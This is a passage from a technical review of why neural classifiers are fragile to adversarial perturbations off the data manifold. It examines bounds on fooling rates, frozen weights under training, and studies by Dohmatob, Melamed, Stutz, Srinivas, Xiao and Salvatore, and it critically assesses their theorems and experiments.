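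They define the fooling rate as the share of inputs in one predicted class that some perturbation in V of length at most ε moves to the other class. This definition ignores the true labels, which makes little difference if the classifier is accurate. Their bounds depend on two properties of the network.

- The margin at a point is M(x) = |N(x)|/‖∇N(x)‖, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.
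- The alignment α is the length of the part of the unit gradient that lies in V. An alignment of 1 means that V contains the gradient, and 0 means that V is orthogonal to it.

For a flat boundary, a step of length ε inside V moves the input at most α·ε towards the boundary. The attacker therefore succeeds exactly when M(x) ≤ α·ε.

A curved boundary requires some allowance for changes in the gradient. Suppose that the gradient has length at least β and alignment at least α, and that it changes by at most θ over any step of length up to R. A step of length ε ≤ R along the part of the gradient in V lowers the score by at least ε·α·‖∇N(x)‖ to first order, and the changes in the gradient can undo at most ε·θ of this. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that

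fooling rate ≥ share of inputs with M(x) ≤ (α − θ/β)·ε, minus δ + γ,

where δ is the share of inputs whose alignment is below α and γ is the share whose gradient is shorter than β. If V is random, the bound applies to the average over choices of V.

They prove a similar result for smooth networks whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L. The condition on the margin is M(x) ≤ α·ε/2, and the result holds only for ε up to α·β/L. Some such limit is necessary. If one class occupies a ball, an attacker who starts outside it and can move only within a plane may never reach it, because the plane can miss the ball.

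A random subspace of dimension h has an alignment of about √(h/D) with any fixed gradient, so an attacker restricted to it needs a step √(D/h) times as long as in the whole space. For inputs of length √D and a margin of order 1, the ratio of step length to input length is then of order 1/√h. Dohmatob and colleagues give an example with normally distributed data and a flat boundary through the origin, in which a random subspace of dimension √D and a perturbation of length D^(1/4) are enough to fool about 68% of the inputs in one class. At D = 784, the subspace has 28 dimensions and the perturbation is 19% as long as a typical input. For the 1,665 coordinates in the ImageNet attack, 1/√h is about 2.5%.

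Dohmatob and colleagues also consider subspaces that an attacker chooses using the gradients. Principal component analysis of the gradient directions at many inputs finds the directions they most share. If h such directions account for a share s of the total squared length, the gradient's alignment with the subspace they span is at least α for all but at most a share (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of inputs. With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, at most about 13% of inputs are exceptions. When one direction accounts for a large share, a single universal perturbation can make the network misclassify many inputs.

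### Choosing the off-manifold subspace

Dohmatob and colleagues' bound covers the off-manifold subspace, though they do not single it out. In a random two-layer network, the alignment of this subspace is about √(g/D), or 0.90 for the MNIST dimensions and 0.96 for CIFAR-10, so restricting an attacker to it weakens the attack only slightly.

One corollary extends the bound to lazily trained two-layer networks, using the lemmas that Wang and colleagues prove about the score, the gradient's length and its changes. For subspaces with enough alignment, it provides a perturbation that lies entirely off the manifold, which the original lazy-training theorem does not provide. Training can lower the alignment, but only to about 0.79 by the earlier worst-case estimate for D = 784 and C = 10. The corollary also requires the lemmas' restrictive width conditions.

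The corollary's definition of lazy training is also a problem. Dohmatob and colleagues let a weight vector move by a fraction of order 1/√m of its starting length, which is √D times as far as Wang and colleagues allow. Over that distance, scores could grow as √D, and the lemmas no longer apply. The corollary is better supported if we read it as a statement about the smaller lazy ball that Wang and colleagues use.

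For networks that do not train lazily, the margin divided by the alignment is more informative than either alone, since

M(x)/α = |N(x)| / (length of the off-manifold part of the gradient).

Melamed and colleagues bound this part of the gradient for flat data, so the missing step for ordinary trained ReLU networks is a proof that θ is small enough.

The fooling rate depends on the whole distribution of scores. Suppose that the scores in one predicted class are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and that the off-manifold gradient has length 0.68, as in the CIFAR-10 example. If the gradient stays constant, an off-manifold perturbation of length 5, which is 9% of an image's length, changes the prediction for every input with a score below 3.4, or 34% of the class. If the gradient can change by 0.1 along the way, the bound still guarantees a fooling rate of 29%.

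To test their bounds, Dohmatob and colleagues attacked two-layer networks of width 100 on simulated data with D = 784. Some networks were entirely random, and others had only their output weights trained. They also attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, fully trained on MNIST 0s and 8s. In random subspaces of various dimensions, the measured fooling rates were never below the predicted ones. However, the predictions set θ to zero and R to infinity, which amounts to treating each network as linear. The experiments therefore support the linear estimate but do not test the assumptions about changing gradients. The experiments also used random subspaces and common gradient directions, not directions orthogonal to the data.

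### Upper bounds and lower bounds

The rates in the table are upper bounds on the size of the smallest successful perturbation, so the true minimum may be much smaller. The 66% for Haldar and colleagues therefore does not mean that a converged network can withstand perturbations of 10% or 20% of the input's length, and the table cannot be used to rank the networks by robustness.

The constants can make an upper bound too large to be informative. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the full bound from Melamed and colleagues for a score of 1 is 85% of the image's length. It rises to 180% with the MNIST dimensions and the same share of opposing neurons.

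Haldar and colleagues' constants are far larger. They assume that the clusters stay nearly orthogonal, which limits each offset to less than 1% of a cluster centre's length. Under that limit, the off-manifold perturbation their proof constructs is always more than 3,000 times as long as the input, and even the linear estimate is at least about 90 times as long. The theorem with its stated constants therefore does not establish that a small off-manifold ℓ2 perturbation exists. A sharper proof might allow longer offsets. Their simulations use offsets as long as the centres, and for those the linear estimate with ten clusters is about 45% of the input's length.

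A lower bound gives a distance within which no attack can succeed. For random networks, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* provides a lower bound that matches the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not automatically carry over to lazily trained networks, whose scores can differ from their values at initialization.

For frozen components, the earlier estimate of how far a random matrix can stretch a vector gives a lower bound. With standard starting weights and inputs of length √D, no off-manifold perturbation shorter than about

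|N(x)| / (√m + √g)

of the input's length can change the prediction. When m is at most g, this is at least |N(x)|/(2√g), the same order as the upper bound. Take a CIFAR-10-sized network with eight neurons, two of them active and opposing a score of 1. The smallest off-manifold perturbation is then between 1.8% and 85% of the image's length. At a width of 10,000, the lower bound falls to 0.65%, and the theorem of Melamed and colleagues provides no upper bound at all.

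Dohmatob and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the fooling rate for convex scores, whose graphs never fall below their tangent planes. A perturbation in V cannot lower such a score faster than the gradient predicts, so the fooling rate is at most the share of inputs with M(x) ≤ α·ε, where α is now the largest alignment at any input. For a flat boundary, this equals the lower bound. A ReLU network with output weights of both signs is generally not convex, so an attacker may succeed with a smaller perturbation than the gradient at x suggests.

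Attack experiments cannot fill this gap. A successful attack only gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, and if a 20-step attack fails at some length, a stronger attack might still succeed. Haldar and colleagues say that their simulations validate the tightness of their bounds, but the simulations show at most that the thresholds follow the predicted trend, which is weaker evidence than a proof that no shorter perturbation works.

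Varying D alone also does little to distinguish the accounts of lazy training and frozen components, because 1/√D and 1/√g differ by less than 12% when at least 80% of the directions are off-manifold. A better test would raise d while keeping D, the input's length and the typical score fixed. If d rises from 10% to 90% of D, g falls by a factor of nine, so the off-manifold distance should triple, while the unrestricted distance in a random network should stay about the same. Haldar and colleagues came close to this test when they raised d at a fixed D in a simulation. Their inputs lengthen with d, however, so one would first have to divide the thresholds by the input's length.

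## Do the results reach curved data and deeper networks?

Most of the theorems behind these rates assume flat data, two-layer networks or both. Photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, and the networks that classify them usually have many layers. Curvature matters most for the frozen-weight account.

### How curvature unfreezes weights

Gradient descent moves a first-layer weight vector only within the span of the training examples, so the frozen directions are those orthogonal to every example. Their number depends on the dimension of that span, which can be far larger than the manifold's dimension d.

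A circle around the origin is one-dimensional but spans a plane, so in D dimensions training cannot affect the D − 2 directions outside that plane. At each point of the circle, D − 1 directions are orthogonal to the tangent, and training can affect only one of them, the line through the centre.

The curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin Dt) is also one-dimensional, but its points span all D dimensions, so a large enough training set leaves no direction of the weights frozen. For evenly spaced values of t, every coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so a linear model trained with squared loss learns at the same rate in every direction, including the D − 1 directions orthogonal to the curve at any point.

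A shallow arc lies between these cases. For the points (t, 0.1t²) with t from −1 to 1, the mean square of the second coordinate is 0.002, compared with 0.33 for the first. By the slow-learning estimate, the second weight takes about 170 times as many steps to learn as the first.

The size of the training set matters too, because n examples span at most n dimensions. Training on ten points from the sine curve in 100 dimensions leaves the weights frozen along 90 directions. Most other points on the curve have components along those directions, so the frozen weights also cause errors on ordinary test inputs.

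Curvature may matter less for images than these examples suggest. If CIFAR-10 has a local dimension of 26, the top of the range Pope and colleagues found, then 3,046 directions are orthogonal to the tangent space at each image. At most 7% of these can lie within the span of the 216 leading principal components. Images vary little along the rest, and the slow-learning account applies there.

### Perturbations orthogonal to the tangent space

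Melamed and colleagues pose the general case as an informal open problem. Suppose a network is trained on examples from a manifold, and let x be a point on that manifold. Under what conditions on the manifold, the data distribution and the network does x have a small adversarial perturbation orthogonal to the tangent space at x?

They describe their theorem as the special case in which all tangent spaces are equal, but it needs a stronger condition, that all the data lie in one subspace. Two parallel sheets, for example, share a tangent space, yet training changes the weights along the direction between them. Haldar and colleagues' 2024 theorem allows separate flat pieces, but its constants are too large to guarantee a small perturbation.

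The flat theorem already covers some curved manifolds. If a manifold lies in a subspace of dimension s, a perturbation orthogonal to that subspace is also orthogonal to every tangent space, so the theorem applies with D − s in place of g. For example, Melamed and colleagues experimented on a sphere of about 28 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. The sphere is curved, but at least 755 directions are orthogonal to all of it, so the experiment still tests the mechanism from the flat case.

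The result for lazily trained networks extends to curved data. The tangent space at a fixed x is a fixed subspace, so the earlier estimate that about g/D of the gradient's squared length lies in off-manifold directions holds however the manifold curves elsewhere. The lemmas of Wang and colleagues then give a perturbation of the required kind, but only at the extreme widths they assume.

Neither argument covers a network trained far outside the lazy regime on data like the sine curve. Experiments suggest that such networks can be fragile too. On the artificial curved data of Shamir and colleagues, adversarial perturbations lay in off-manifold directions far more than expected by chance. Frozen weights would not explain this result.

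*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) sets up a general framework for robustness on curved data. It allows any compact, smooth manifold and any score function whose rate of change is locally bounded. Each data point has an escape energy, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary along an allowed path. The escape set at level δ contains the points whose escape energy is at most δ.

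For example, on the unit circle in the x₁x₂-plane, with the score x₁ + 10x₃ and steps allowed only along x₃, the escape energy at (cos t, sin t, 0) is |cos t|/10. The escape set is therefore a third of the circle at 0.05 and the whole circle at 0.1.

Huang calls the theory's scope "structural rather than algorithmic". The theory takes the score as given, and it allows both fragile scores and scores that never change off the manifold. The framework can therefore express the open problem, but solving it also requires assumptions about training.

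### Frozen weights in deeper networks

The results extend more easily to deeper networks than to curved data. If the first layer is fully connected, the gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer neuron's weights is still a multiple of the input x, whatever layers follow. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) proves that the component of the first-layer weights orthogonal to a data subspace therefore keeps its starting value at any depth.

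They illustrate this with an MNIST classifier that gets 98% of test digits right. They chose the direction in which the digits vary least, where the variance is about 5 × 10¹⁶ times smaller than in the direction in which they vary most. Changing the first-layer weights along this direction affected the output for a digit only when they also moved the digit in that direction. A variance that small is effectively zero, so the example shows what happens in an exactly flat direction but provides little evidence about directions with low but nonzero variance.

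The lemma also lets us extend the earlier estimate of the off-manifold gradient to any depth. Let vᵢ be the derivative of the output with respect to the input of first-layer neuron i. The off-manifold gradient is then v₁f₁ + … + vₘfₘ, where the fᵢ are the frozen components. As in the two-layer case, these are independent of everything that training changes, including v, so the gradient's length is about

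‖v‖ · √(g/D).

With two layers, ‖v‖² is the sum of uᵢ² over the active neurons, which gives the earlier result. In a deeper network, training can make v longer or shorter. But if the network has no biases, the score equals v·h, where h is the vector of first-layer outputs, so ‖v‖ is at least |N(x)|/‖h‖. To first order, the off-manifold perturbation then has length at most about ‖h‖·√(D/g).

For a CIFAR-10 image and 100 first-layer neurons at their usual starting scale, this is about 7.3, or 13% of the image's length. It grows as the network gets wider and as training enlarges the on-manifold weights. A proof would also have to show that the gradient stays large as the input moves away from the data. This step is also missing for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks.

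The bounds that He and colleagues prove for deep ReLU networks go the other way. A perturbation z changes the first layer's inputs by Fz, where F is the matrix of frozen components. Each later layer multiplies the change by at most its operator norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. For a network with L layers of weights,

|N(x + z) − N(x)| ≤ ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · ‖Fz‖.

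Their theorem refines this for the average squared change over the data. Such bounds cannot show that a small adversarial perturbation exists. He et al. claim only that their theory may explain off-manifold adversarial examples. They also point out that narrow later layers do not solve the problem, because flat training data contain no off-manifold inputs, so the network cannot learn to filter them out.

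### What depth does in linear networks

In a deep linear network, which has no ReLUs, the output is w·x, where w is the product of all the layers' weights. Training doesn't change the off-manifold part of the first layer's weights, but it does change the later layers that multiply it, so the off-manifold part of w can grow or shrink.

He et al. analyse this for very small gradient steps and a "balanced" start, in which the layers have matching sizes. Their equations imply that the off-manifold part of w stays proportional to ‖w‖^(1 − 1/L). The table shows what this implies for a network with one on-manifold and one off-manifold coordinate, where the best on-manifold weight is 1.

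| Starting weights in w (on-manifold, off-manifold) | Final off-manifold weight, 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers | Limit of many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 1.33 |
| 3.2, 2.4 | 2.40 | 1.68 | 1.08 | 0.75 |

If the on-manifold weight starts too small, training enlarges the off-manifold weight along with the later layers. If it starts too large, training shrinks both. He et al. call the first a side effect of depth and the second a regularisation effect.

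Much of the apparent effect of depth comes from holding the starting product fixed. In the first row, a deeper network needs larger first-layer weights to start from the same w. If we instead fix the frozen part of the first layer at 0.4 and start from a small w, the final off-manifold weight is 0.42 with two layers, 0.43 with five and 0.44 in the infinite-depth limit. Starting the first layer with smaller weights should therefore protect deep linear networks too, as it did in the three-layer experiments of Melamed and colleagues.

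He and colleagues also trained ReLU networks of several depths on data with d = 3 and g = 2. The average squared change in the output grew with the square of the distance from the subspace and with the square of the frozen weights, as their bounds predict. Weight decay reduced this change but raised both the training error and the test error, even though they measured test error on inputs displaced from the subspace.

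### Adding noise off the subspace

Noise in the training inputs can make frozen weights trainable. Suppose that every input receives random noise with standard deviation σ in each off-manifold direction, while its label stays the same. With unlimited data, the best off-manifold weights would be zero. With n examples, the noise correlates with the labels by chance, at a level of order 1/√n, and the smaller the noise, the larger the weights that exploit this correlation. For linear networks, He and colleagues prove that the best off-manifold weights have a length of at most

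C / (σ√n)

with high probability when n is large. The constant C depends on the data and the labels.

With C = 1 and σ = 0.01, the bound is 1 for 10,000 examples and 0.1 for a million. Adding weak noise to a small dataset can therefore do harm, because the weights that best fit the noisy data may be larger than the random weights they replace. Learning them also takes time of order 1/σ², the same delay as in the slow-learning account.

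ReLU networks seem to need much more data than linear networks. In experiments with two to six layers and up to ten off-manifold dimensions, He and colleagues found that the average squared change in the output fell roughly as 1/(σ²·n^β), where n is the number of examples and β was between 0.33 and 0.46. In linear networks, β is 1. Halving the squared change therefore takes twice as many examples in a linear network, but almost six times as many in a ReLU network with β = 0.4. β did not clearly depend on the number of off-manifold dimensions.

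On a curved manifold, the target of training with noise orthogonal to the tangent space is to give each input the label of the nearest manifold point. This works only within the manifold's reach, the distance up to which every input has a unique nearest point. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, since its centre is equally close to all its points. Stronger noise can give the same input conflicting labels. He and colleagues describe this target but do not prove that gradient descent finds it.

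### Convolutional networks and transformers

The lemma about frozen weights does not apply to convolutional networks, even when the images lie exactly in a subspace. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every patch of an image, so the gradient for the filter is a weighted sum of patches. Only directions orthogonal to every patch in every training image stay frozen. A 3 × 3 filter for colour images has 27 weights, and the patches of a varied set of photographs almost certainly span all 27 dimensions, which would leave no direction frozen. In transformers that cut an image into patches and multiply each by the same matrix, the frozen directions are also only those orthogonal to every patch.

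Such networks can still be fragile off the manifold for another reason. In a fully connected network, training doesn't change the weights on border pixels that are black in every digit. A convolutional filter uses the same weights on the border as in the centre, so it responds to a stroke drawn on the border much as it would to part of a digit. An image with such a stroke is off the manifold, even though its patches resemble patches of the training digits. Melamed and colleagues leave deeper and convolutional networks to future work.

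### Near-linearity at the scale of an attack

All the linear estimates assume that the network stays nearly linear between an input and its adversarial example. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed and colleagues call this range the mesoscopic scale. For inputs of length √D, it covers steps much shorter than √D but long enough for some neurons to switch. The network is nearly linear at this scale if the change in its gradient, relative to the gradient's length, vanishes as D grows. Their theorem proves this for smooth two-layer networks, but only for off-manifold steps from flat data.

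Their experiments go much further than the theorem. They measured how much the gradient changed along a step in two adversarially trained networks, a convolutional one for CIFAR-100 and a transformer for ImageNet. The relative change was very small for random steps and larger for steps along the gradient. The average relative change was about the same in both networks, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many coordinates as CIFAR-100 inputs.

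Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity, but their definition requires the relative change to shrink as D grows. Two networks with different designs, datasets and perturbation limits cannot show that trend. Adversarial training may also make a network more linear than ordinary training does, and the experiment did not separate on-manifold steps from off-manifold ones.

The MALT attack uses a linear estimate of distance to choose which wrong classes to target. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. MALT instead estimates the distance to each class by dividing its shortfall in score by the length of the difference between its gradient and the predicted class's. If one class trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 1, and another trails by 4 with a difference of length 4, the estimated distances are 2 and 1, so MALT starts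 with the second class.

On nine adversarially trained models, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, plus up to seven more out of 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and up to three more out of 5,000 for ImageNet. It ran about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet, mainly because it skips AutoAttack's other attacks. MALT's success shows that linear estimates rank the classes well on deep networks, but they could do so even if their estimates of the distances were inaccurate.

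### Off-manifold gradients in text classifiers

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) applies the frozen-weight theory to explanations of a classifier's decisions. A common method highlights the words with the largest gradients, but if those gradients point mostly off the manifold, the highlighted words may have little to do with the decision.

They say that off-manifold gradients differ very little from their values before training. They base this on the earlier theory, not on a measurement, and the claim is stronger than what the theory proves. The frozen components do not change, but training can change which neurons are active, and the gradient sums only over those. If half the neurons are active before training and an unrelated half are active after it, the cosine similarity between the two off-manifold gradients is only about 0.5.

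A new theorem compares two networks trained on the same subspace from separate random starts. Because their frozen components are independent, their off-manifold gradients are almost uncorrelated, with a cosine similarity of order 1/√g. For CIFAR-10, where g = 2,856, this is about 0.02.

The order of magnitude is right, but the theorem's failure probability of e^(−g/16) + 2e^(−m/2) is too small for output weights of ±1/√m. With half the neurons active, the theorem's bound on the inner product is only 2.8 standard deviations from zero, so about one pair of networks in 200 would exceed it, however large g and m are.

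To filter explanations, Melamed and Caruana train several copies of a classifier, discard the words with long gradients and keep those whose gradients agree best across the copies. For a negative film review from the IMDB collection, the method picked out phrases such as "poor story", while the longest gradients belonged to neutral words. They also show an example with malicious computer scripts. These examples are consistent with the theory, but separately trained networks could also disagree for reasons other than frozen weights.

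The IMDB inputs have 32,000 coordinates, but about 6,000 principal components hold almost all of their variance. Some of the remaining directions, which are nearly empty, come from padding short reviews to 500 words. An attacker can make only limited use of the other empty directions, because each word enters the network as a list of 64 numbers, and a small change to those numbers usually doesn't correspond to any word.

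## Do attacks on real classifiers leave the data manifold?

Studies of real classifiers have to approximate the data manifold, and their answers depend on the approximation. The simplest approach counts the principal components with the most variance as on-manifold directions and the rest as off-manifold. Another estimates the tangent space at each image from its nearest neighbours or with an autoencoder. A third trains a generative model, which turns a short code into an image, and counts every image the model can produce as on the manifold.

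The same perturbation can be on-manifold under one of these definitions and off-manifold under another. If the tangent space at a CIFAR-10 image has 26 dimensions, as in an earlier example, the 500 leading principal components include at least 474 dimensions orthogonal to it. An attack within those 500 components is on-manifold by the first definition but may be almost entirely off-manifold by the second. A generative model adds another complication, because a small change to the code can greatly change many pixels.

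### Ordinary attacks leave the tangent space

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked convolutional networks on these 28 × 28 pixel images with perturbations of ℓ∞ norm up to 0.3. For each perturbed letter, they then searched over the six transformation settings for the closest image on the manifold. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They got the same result on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, where they approximated the manifold by the subspace through an image and its 50 nearest neighbours.

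Ordinary attacks therefore leave the manifold, but so would random noise. With 784 pixels and six on-manifold directions, the off-manifold component of a random perturbation is about 99.6% as long as the whole perturbation. With 50 on-manifold directions, the figure is 97%. As in the dimpled manifold experiments, the angle between an attack and the manifold does not by itself show that networks are especially fragile in off-manifold directions.

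Stutz and colleagues also attacked the networks along the manifold, by changing the latent code of a generative model instead of the pixels. They trained a separate generative model for each class so that the altered image would keep its class. These attacks made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Successful ones were much harder to find than successful pixel attacks.

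They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. More images lowered both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, and the two were closely related on the letters and on EMNIST. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks. On a dataset of faces, the average perturbation size led to the same conclusion.

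A network can therefore get much better at classifying the data without becoming more robust to ordinary attacks. The frozen-weight account predicts this, because the number of training examples does not affect the random gradient off the data. However, these networks were convolutional and trained with Adam, weight decay and batch normalisation, so the theorems about frozen weights do not cover them.

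### Noise of equal size on and off the manifold

An attacker has far more directions to choose from off the manifold than along it. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) largely removed this advantage by using random noise of a fixed size. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, projected noise either onto it or onto the directions orthogonal to it, and measured how much the noise changed a ResNet-18's class probabilities on CIFAR-10.

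Networks with little or no robust training responded more strongly to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise of equal length. A gradient pointing in a random direction would give equal responses, so this is better evidence of a special off-manifold weakness than the angles are. The difference is larger for an attacker, who can follow the gradient instead of adding random noise. Even if noise of equal length had the same effect in both kinds of direction, the off-manifold part of the gradient would be √(g/d) times as long as the on-manifold part, where g and d are the numbers of off-manifold and on-manifold dimensions. For g = 2,856 and d = 216, it would be 3.6 times as long.

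Srinivas and colleagues then trained networks for robustness by several methods, including a penalty on the length of the input gradient. As they strengthened this training, the networks responded less to off-manifold noise but about as much as before to on-manifold noise. With still stronger training, the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

They suggest a reason for this order. The penalty is the sum of the squared lengths of the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient. A network can't tell the classes apart without the on-manifold part, so shortening that part makes the training examples harder to fit. Training can shorten the off-manifold part without this effect. Their argument is informal and assumes the two parts can change independently.

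This may also explain why the gradients of robust networks look meaningful to people. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, the off-manifold share of a network's average squared response to the noise equals the off-manifold share of its squared gradient length. If a network barely responds to off-manifold noise, its gradient therefore lies almost within the tangent space, where changes to an image look like changes to its content. They also compared the gradients with the directions in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more typical of its class. The similarity was highest at intermediate levels of robust training and fell when training was so strong that the network became inaccurate.

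### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that on-manifold attacks deserve more attention because they found such attacks more successful than off-manifold ones. Their first attack changes the latent code of a generative model. The table shows accuracy after an ordinary pixel attack and after this generative attack.

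| Training | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, generative | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, generative | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | 3.9% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary attacks | 95.5% | 15.5% | 50.2% | 8.5% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Generative attacks | 2.1% | 96.8% | 3.2% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Both | 95.7% | 96.0% | 49.8% | 28.5% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

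Against networks trained on unperturbed images, the generative attack succeeded more often than the ordinary attack only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. It was far more successful against networks trained to resist ordinary attacks, but those networks had not been trained on generative ones. The success rates are also hard to compare because the ordinary attack limited the change to each pixel, while the generative attack limited only the change to the code. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the generative attack's images can be far from the originals.

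The table shows that the two weaknesses are largely separate. Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other, while training against both protected MNIST networks almost fully. Projecting inputs onto the set of images that the generative model can produce would not stop the generative attack, because the attack's images are already in that set.

The second attack avoids the problem of size because Xiao and colleagues limited the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. They confined it to either the 500 principal components with the most variance in the image's class or the 500 with the least. A Wide-ResNet-28 trained on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images had 92% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 12% when the perturbation was confined to the high-variance components, 22% when it was confined to the low-variance components, and 5% under an unrestricted attack.

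They take this as evidence that on-manifold attacks are stronger, but perturbations confined to the last 500 components, along which images vary very little, still reduced accuracy by 70 percentage points. Giving both attacks the same number of directions also removes the main advantage of an off-manifold attacker, who can normally use most of the 3,072 directions.

The results for adversarially trained networks are less clear. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% under two attacks, each confined to 1,000 components, but in their text they attribute the lower accuracy to the components with the least variance, which contradicts their conclusion. Both accuracies are below the 73.22% reported for an unrestricted attack. A confined attack cannot be stronger than the best unrestricted attack of the same size, so either the attacks had different size limits or the unrestricted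 attack missed many adversarial examples.

For ordinary networks, Xiao and colleagues found greater sensitivity on the manifold, while Srinivas and colleagues found greater sensitivity off it. These results seem to conflict, but both can be right if networks are most sensitive along directions in which the data vary across the whole dataset but not around the image under attack. Such directions are among the leading principal components but outside the tangent space. The offsets between clusters in the convergence account are examples. No study has tested this explanation by measuring both kinds of sensitivity in the same networks.

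### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the dimension of a network's classes instead of the direction of attacks. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with over 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from an image of random pixels and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the confidence passes 90%, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.

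They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. One is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high. The other is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. It equals 10 if ten components share the variance equally and the others have none, and it equals D if all the components have the same variance.

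The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, and about 10 for the photographs in a class. The nearest-neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. A network would therefore confidently classify exponentially many images as cats when a person sees no cat in them.

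The difference was even larger on ImageNet, where inputs had 150,528 dimensions. The participation ratio was over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. It was over 135,000 for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP's set had about the same dimension for a prompt of random letters as for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom".

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues model a perceptual manifold as a solid ellipsoid of dimension q, centred at a random point among all images. If R is the root-mean-square length of its semi-axes, the expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

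(D − q)/6 + max(0, √(q/6) − R)².

The first term comes from the D − q directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of them, the gap between the random image and the centre is the difference of two independent random pixel values, which has variance 1/6. The second term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's q directions, if we treat the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R.

In simulations with D = 3,072 and semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives about 11 for the full-dimensional case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which is a poor approximation when the semi-axes differ this much. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 norm of about 7, while the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a norm of at most 1.7. The model therefore shows how distance can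 shrink as the data's dimension grows, but it does not account for perturbations as small as those in real attacks.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, although nobody had trained them to reduce this dimension. Lower-dimensional manifolds were also farther from random images, with squared distances ranging from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs of other classes were slightly smaller but followed the same trend. The table shows four of the networks.

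| Network | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Participation ratio | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | about 3,060 | noise |
| Adversarial training, 2020 | 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | noise |
| Adversarial training with extra data, 2020 | 60.04% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | horse and dog recognisable |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | deer, dog and horse recognisable |

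The most robust networks still had an average participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of photographs. The main directions of variation in their samples matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance. In photographs, power falls with the square of spatial frequency, so broad patterns dominate fine ones. The robust networks' samples came closer to this falloff but did not match it, and for most classes they still looked like noise.

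### Whether dimension causes the fragility

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become robust until their perceptual manifolds are as low-dimensional as human ones. Their evidence is a correlation, and part of it may come from the sampling method. Sampling starts from images of random pixels, which have a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network becomes confident after only a tiny change, the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays near 3,072. The dimension and the distance from random images therefore both depend on how far the sampler moved, so the method itself produces some relation between them.

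Salvatore and colleagues' comparison with people is also uneven, because it sets all the images a network accepts as cats against photographs of cats, not against all the images a person would accept. A person still recognises a cat when independent noise is added to every pixel, so the set a person would accept extends in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio largely ignores faint noise, so this objection weakens the nearest-neighbour comparison more than the participation-ratio result.

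A network can also be robust off the manifold when the set of inputs it assigns to each class has very high dimension. If it projects every input onto the 216 leading principal components before classifying it, each set extends freely in the other 2,856 directions, and no perturbation along them can change a prediction. This kind of robustness depends on where the decision boundary lies relative to the data.

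Adversarial training could cause both trends across the 18 networks. If it makes the input gradient smaller, an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change a prediction, and the sampler has to move further from noise to reach high confidence. One could test this directly by training an ordinary network to give low confidence on random noise, which should lower the measured dimension without changing the network much near photographs. If the network remained just as fragile, dimension would look more like a symptom than a cause.

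### Features that networks really use

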